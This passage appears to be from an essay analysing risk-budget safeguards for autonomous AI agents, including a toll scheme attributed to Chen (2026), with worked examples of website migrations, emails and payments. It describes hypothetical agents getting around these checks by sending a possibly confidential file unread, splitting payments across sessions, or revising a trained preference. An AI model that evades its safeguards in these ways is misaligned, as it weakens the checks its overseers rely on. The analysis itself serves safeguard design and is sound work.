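The budget is meant to limit the tail risk of the whole task, but the system subtracts the score of each result rather than the risk the agent took. Suppose each step has a 4 per cent chance of a result that scores 24, and otherwise scores 0. With equal weights, the worst 5 per cent of results average 19.2, so a budget of 20 allows the step. If the result scores 0, the budget is still 20 and the next such step is allowed too. Over ten steps, the chance that the total exceeds the budget is 34 per cent. To prevent this, the system would have to subtract 19.2 for each step, even when the result scores 0.

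The check can also stop the agent halfway through a task. Suppose it has to move a website to a new server. Switching off the old server scores 12, and switching on the new one scores 10. With a budget of 20, the agent switches off the old server, has 8 left and can't switch on the new one. The task ends with the website offline unless a retry finds a permitted way to bring it back. The agent's plan is statewise dominated, because stopping before the first step would have left the website running and used none of the budget.

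An agent that looked ahead would not start, but looking ahead can create a different problem. Suppose an agent has to email a file that has a 10 per cent chance of being confidential. Emailing a confidential file has a 20 per cent chance of scoring 40, and every other outcome scores 0. Before the agent opens the file, the chance of a 40 is 2 per cent, so the worst 5 per cent of results average 16 and the check allows the email. If the agent opens the file and finds that it is confidential, that average rises to 40 and the check forbids the email. An agent that wants to finish its task therefore does better to send the file unread. It might even use a slightly worse tool to avoid opening the file, just as the traveller accepted a slower journey to sleep through the traffic report.

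### Charging for side effects

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, borrows from insurance. The scheme puts a price, or toll, on each action that changes something outside the agent and isn't easy to undo, such as a payment or an email. The agent's private reasoning is free. For each action, the contract names a safe default in advance. For sending an email, the default might be saving a draft. The toll is

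risk of the final loss if the agent acts − risk of the final loss if it takes the safe default.

Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure. Suppose γ is 0.001 per dollar and a payment has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1,000 loss, while a draft payment causes none. The payment's average loss is $10, but its toll is 1,000 × ln(0.99 + 0.01e), or about $17.04.

The agent starts with a budget for tolls. Before each action, the system calculates an upper estimate of the toll. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the agent acts and the system subtracts the estimate, even if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person to decide. Chen proves that if the upper estimates are reliable, the total true toll of the actions taken stays within the starting budget with high probability.

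The scheme also prevents an agent from reducing its charge by splitting a payment within one session. Suppose the charge for payments totalling E dollars is E²/10,000 dollars. A single payment of $1,000 incurs a charge of $100. Ten payments of $100 incur charges of $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, which also total $100, because each charge depends on what the agent has already paid out. But if the agent can make half the payments in a second session with a separate account, the total charge falls to $50. Chen acknowledges this gap and says contracts have to close it by grouping related sessions, companies and agents.

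Comparing each action with a safe default helps the agent that is moving the website. Suppose risks add up, and leaving the site offline has a risk of 30. The toll for the first step includes the risk of what the agent is expected to do next, so if the agent is expected to finish the move, the toll for switching off the old server is 12 + 10 = 22. An agent with a budget of 20 never starts, while one with a budget of 25 switches off the old server and has 3 left. Switching on the new server is then much less risky than leaving the site offline, so that step has no toll and the agent finishes.

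The scheme works less well when stopping halfway is merely wasteful. Suppose an agent collects customer data, with a risk of 12, and then emails a report, with a risk of 10. The first toll is again 22, because it includes the email, so an agent with a budget of 25 has 3 left after collecting the data. The email's own toll is 10, since the alternative is a harmless draft, so the system blocks it. The agent has taken the risk of collecting the data for nothing, and would have done better not to start. It would need a budget of 32 to complete a task with a total risk of 22, because the system counts the email's risk twice. If we calculated the first toll on the assumption that the agent won't send the email, the toll would be 12 and the email's risk would count only once. But an agent with a budget of 20 would then start a task that it couldn't finish.

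So basing tolls on a time-consistent risk measure doesn't guarantee that the agent will be time-consistent. The measure never reverses its ranking of two losses, but the budget still constrains the agent at every step. Chen explicitly declines to claim that tolls make an agent's losses stochastically better. The agent might have no safer way to do its job, for example, or it might respond to a charge in one place by causing more harm in another.

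### Should designers mind a dominated safeguard?

Designers add a safeguard because the agent's judgement may be wrong, which is also a reason not to worry too much if the agent considers its own plan dominated. The haulage firm's two small loads were dominated only if its estimates of 1.5 and 0.9 per cent were right. An agent that misjudges risks will also misjudge which plans are dominated in this way. Statewise dominance is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on probabilities. Switching off a website and leaving it offline is worse than not touching it, however badly the agent estimates risks.

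Even then, the safeguard may be worth having. Suppose a check makes an agent abandon 2 per cent of its jobs halfway, at a cost of $50 each, and also prevents a $20,000 mistake in one job out of 5,000. On average, the check costs $1 per job and saves $4. A designer choosing between this check and no check should keep it. But adding a second check on the whole job before the agent starts might save most of the $1 without giving up any protection.

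What the agent loses matters more. The traveller who took the detour lost five minutes on every journey but never risked the 160-minute delay. A designer can accept a loss like that in exchange for protection. But the haulage firm's limit, which was supposed to reduce the risk of an explosion, raised it from 1.5 to 1.79 per cent. If the designer accepts these estimates, no amount of distrust of the agent justifies such a safeguard.

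Dominated plans also give a capable agent a reason to get around the safeguard. The agent that sends a file unread is still obeying the rule, but the rule has made it less careful. If the safeguard is a trained preference instead, the agent may have a reason to revise the preference itself. In both cases, a trap that does almost no harm today could matter more as agents get better at planning, because they will find more ways to avoid it.

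If the agent could override the limit whenever following it would lead to a dominated plan, the limit would no longer work as a safeguard. An agent that wrongly believes its next step is safe will also believe that stopping is wasteful, and will allow itself to continue. The exception has to come from outside the agent's judgement at that moment. A person could approve it, as in Chen's scheme, or the system could reserve enough of the budget to finish a job before letting the agent begin. In the website example, the system would reserve 10 of the 20 units for switching on the new server. The remaining 10 would not cover switching off the old one, so the website would stay online.
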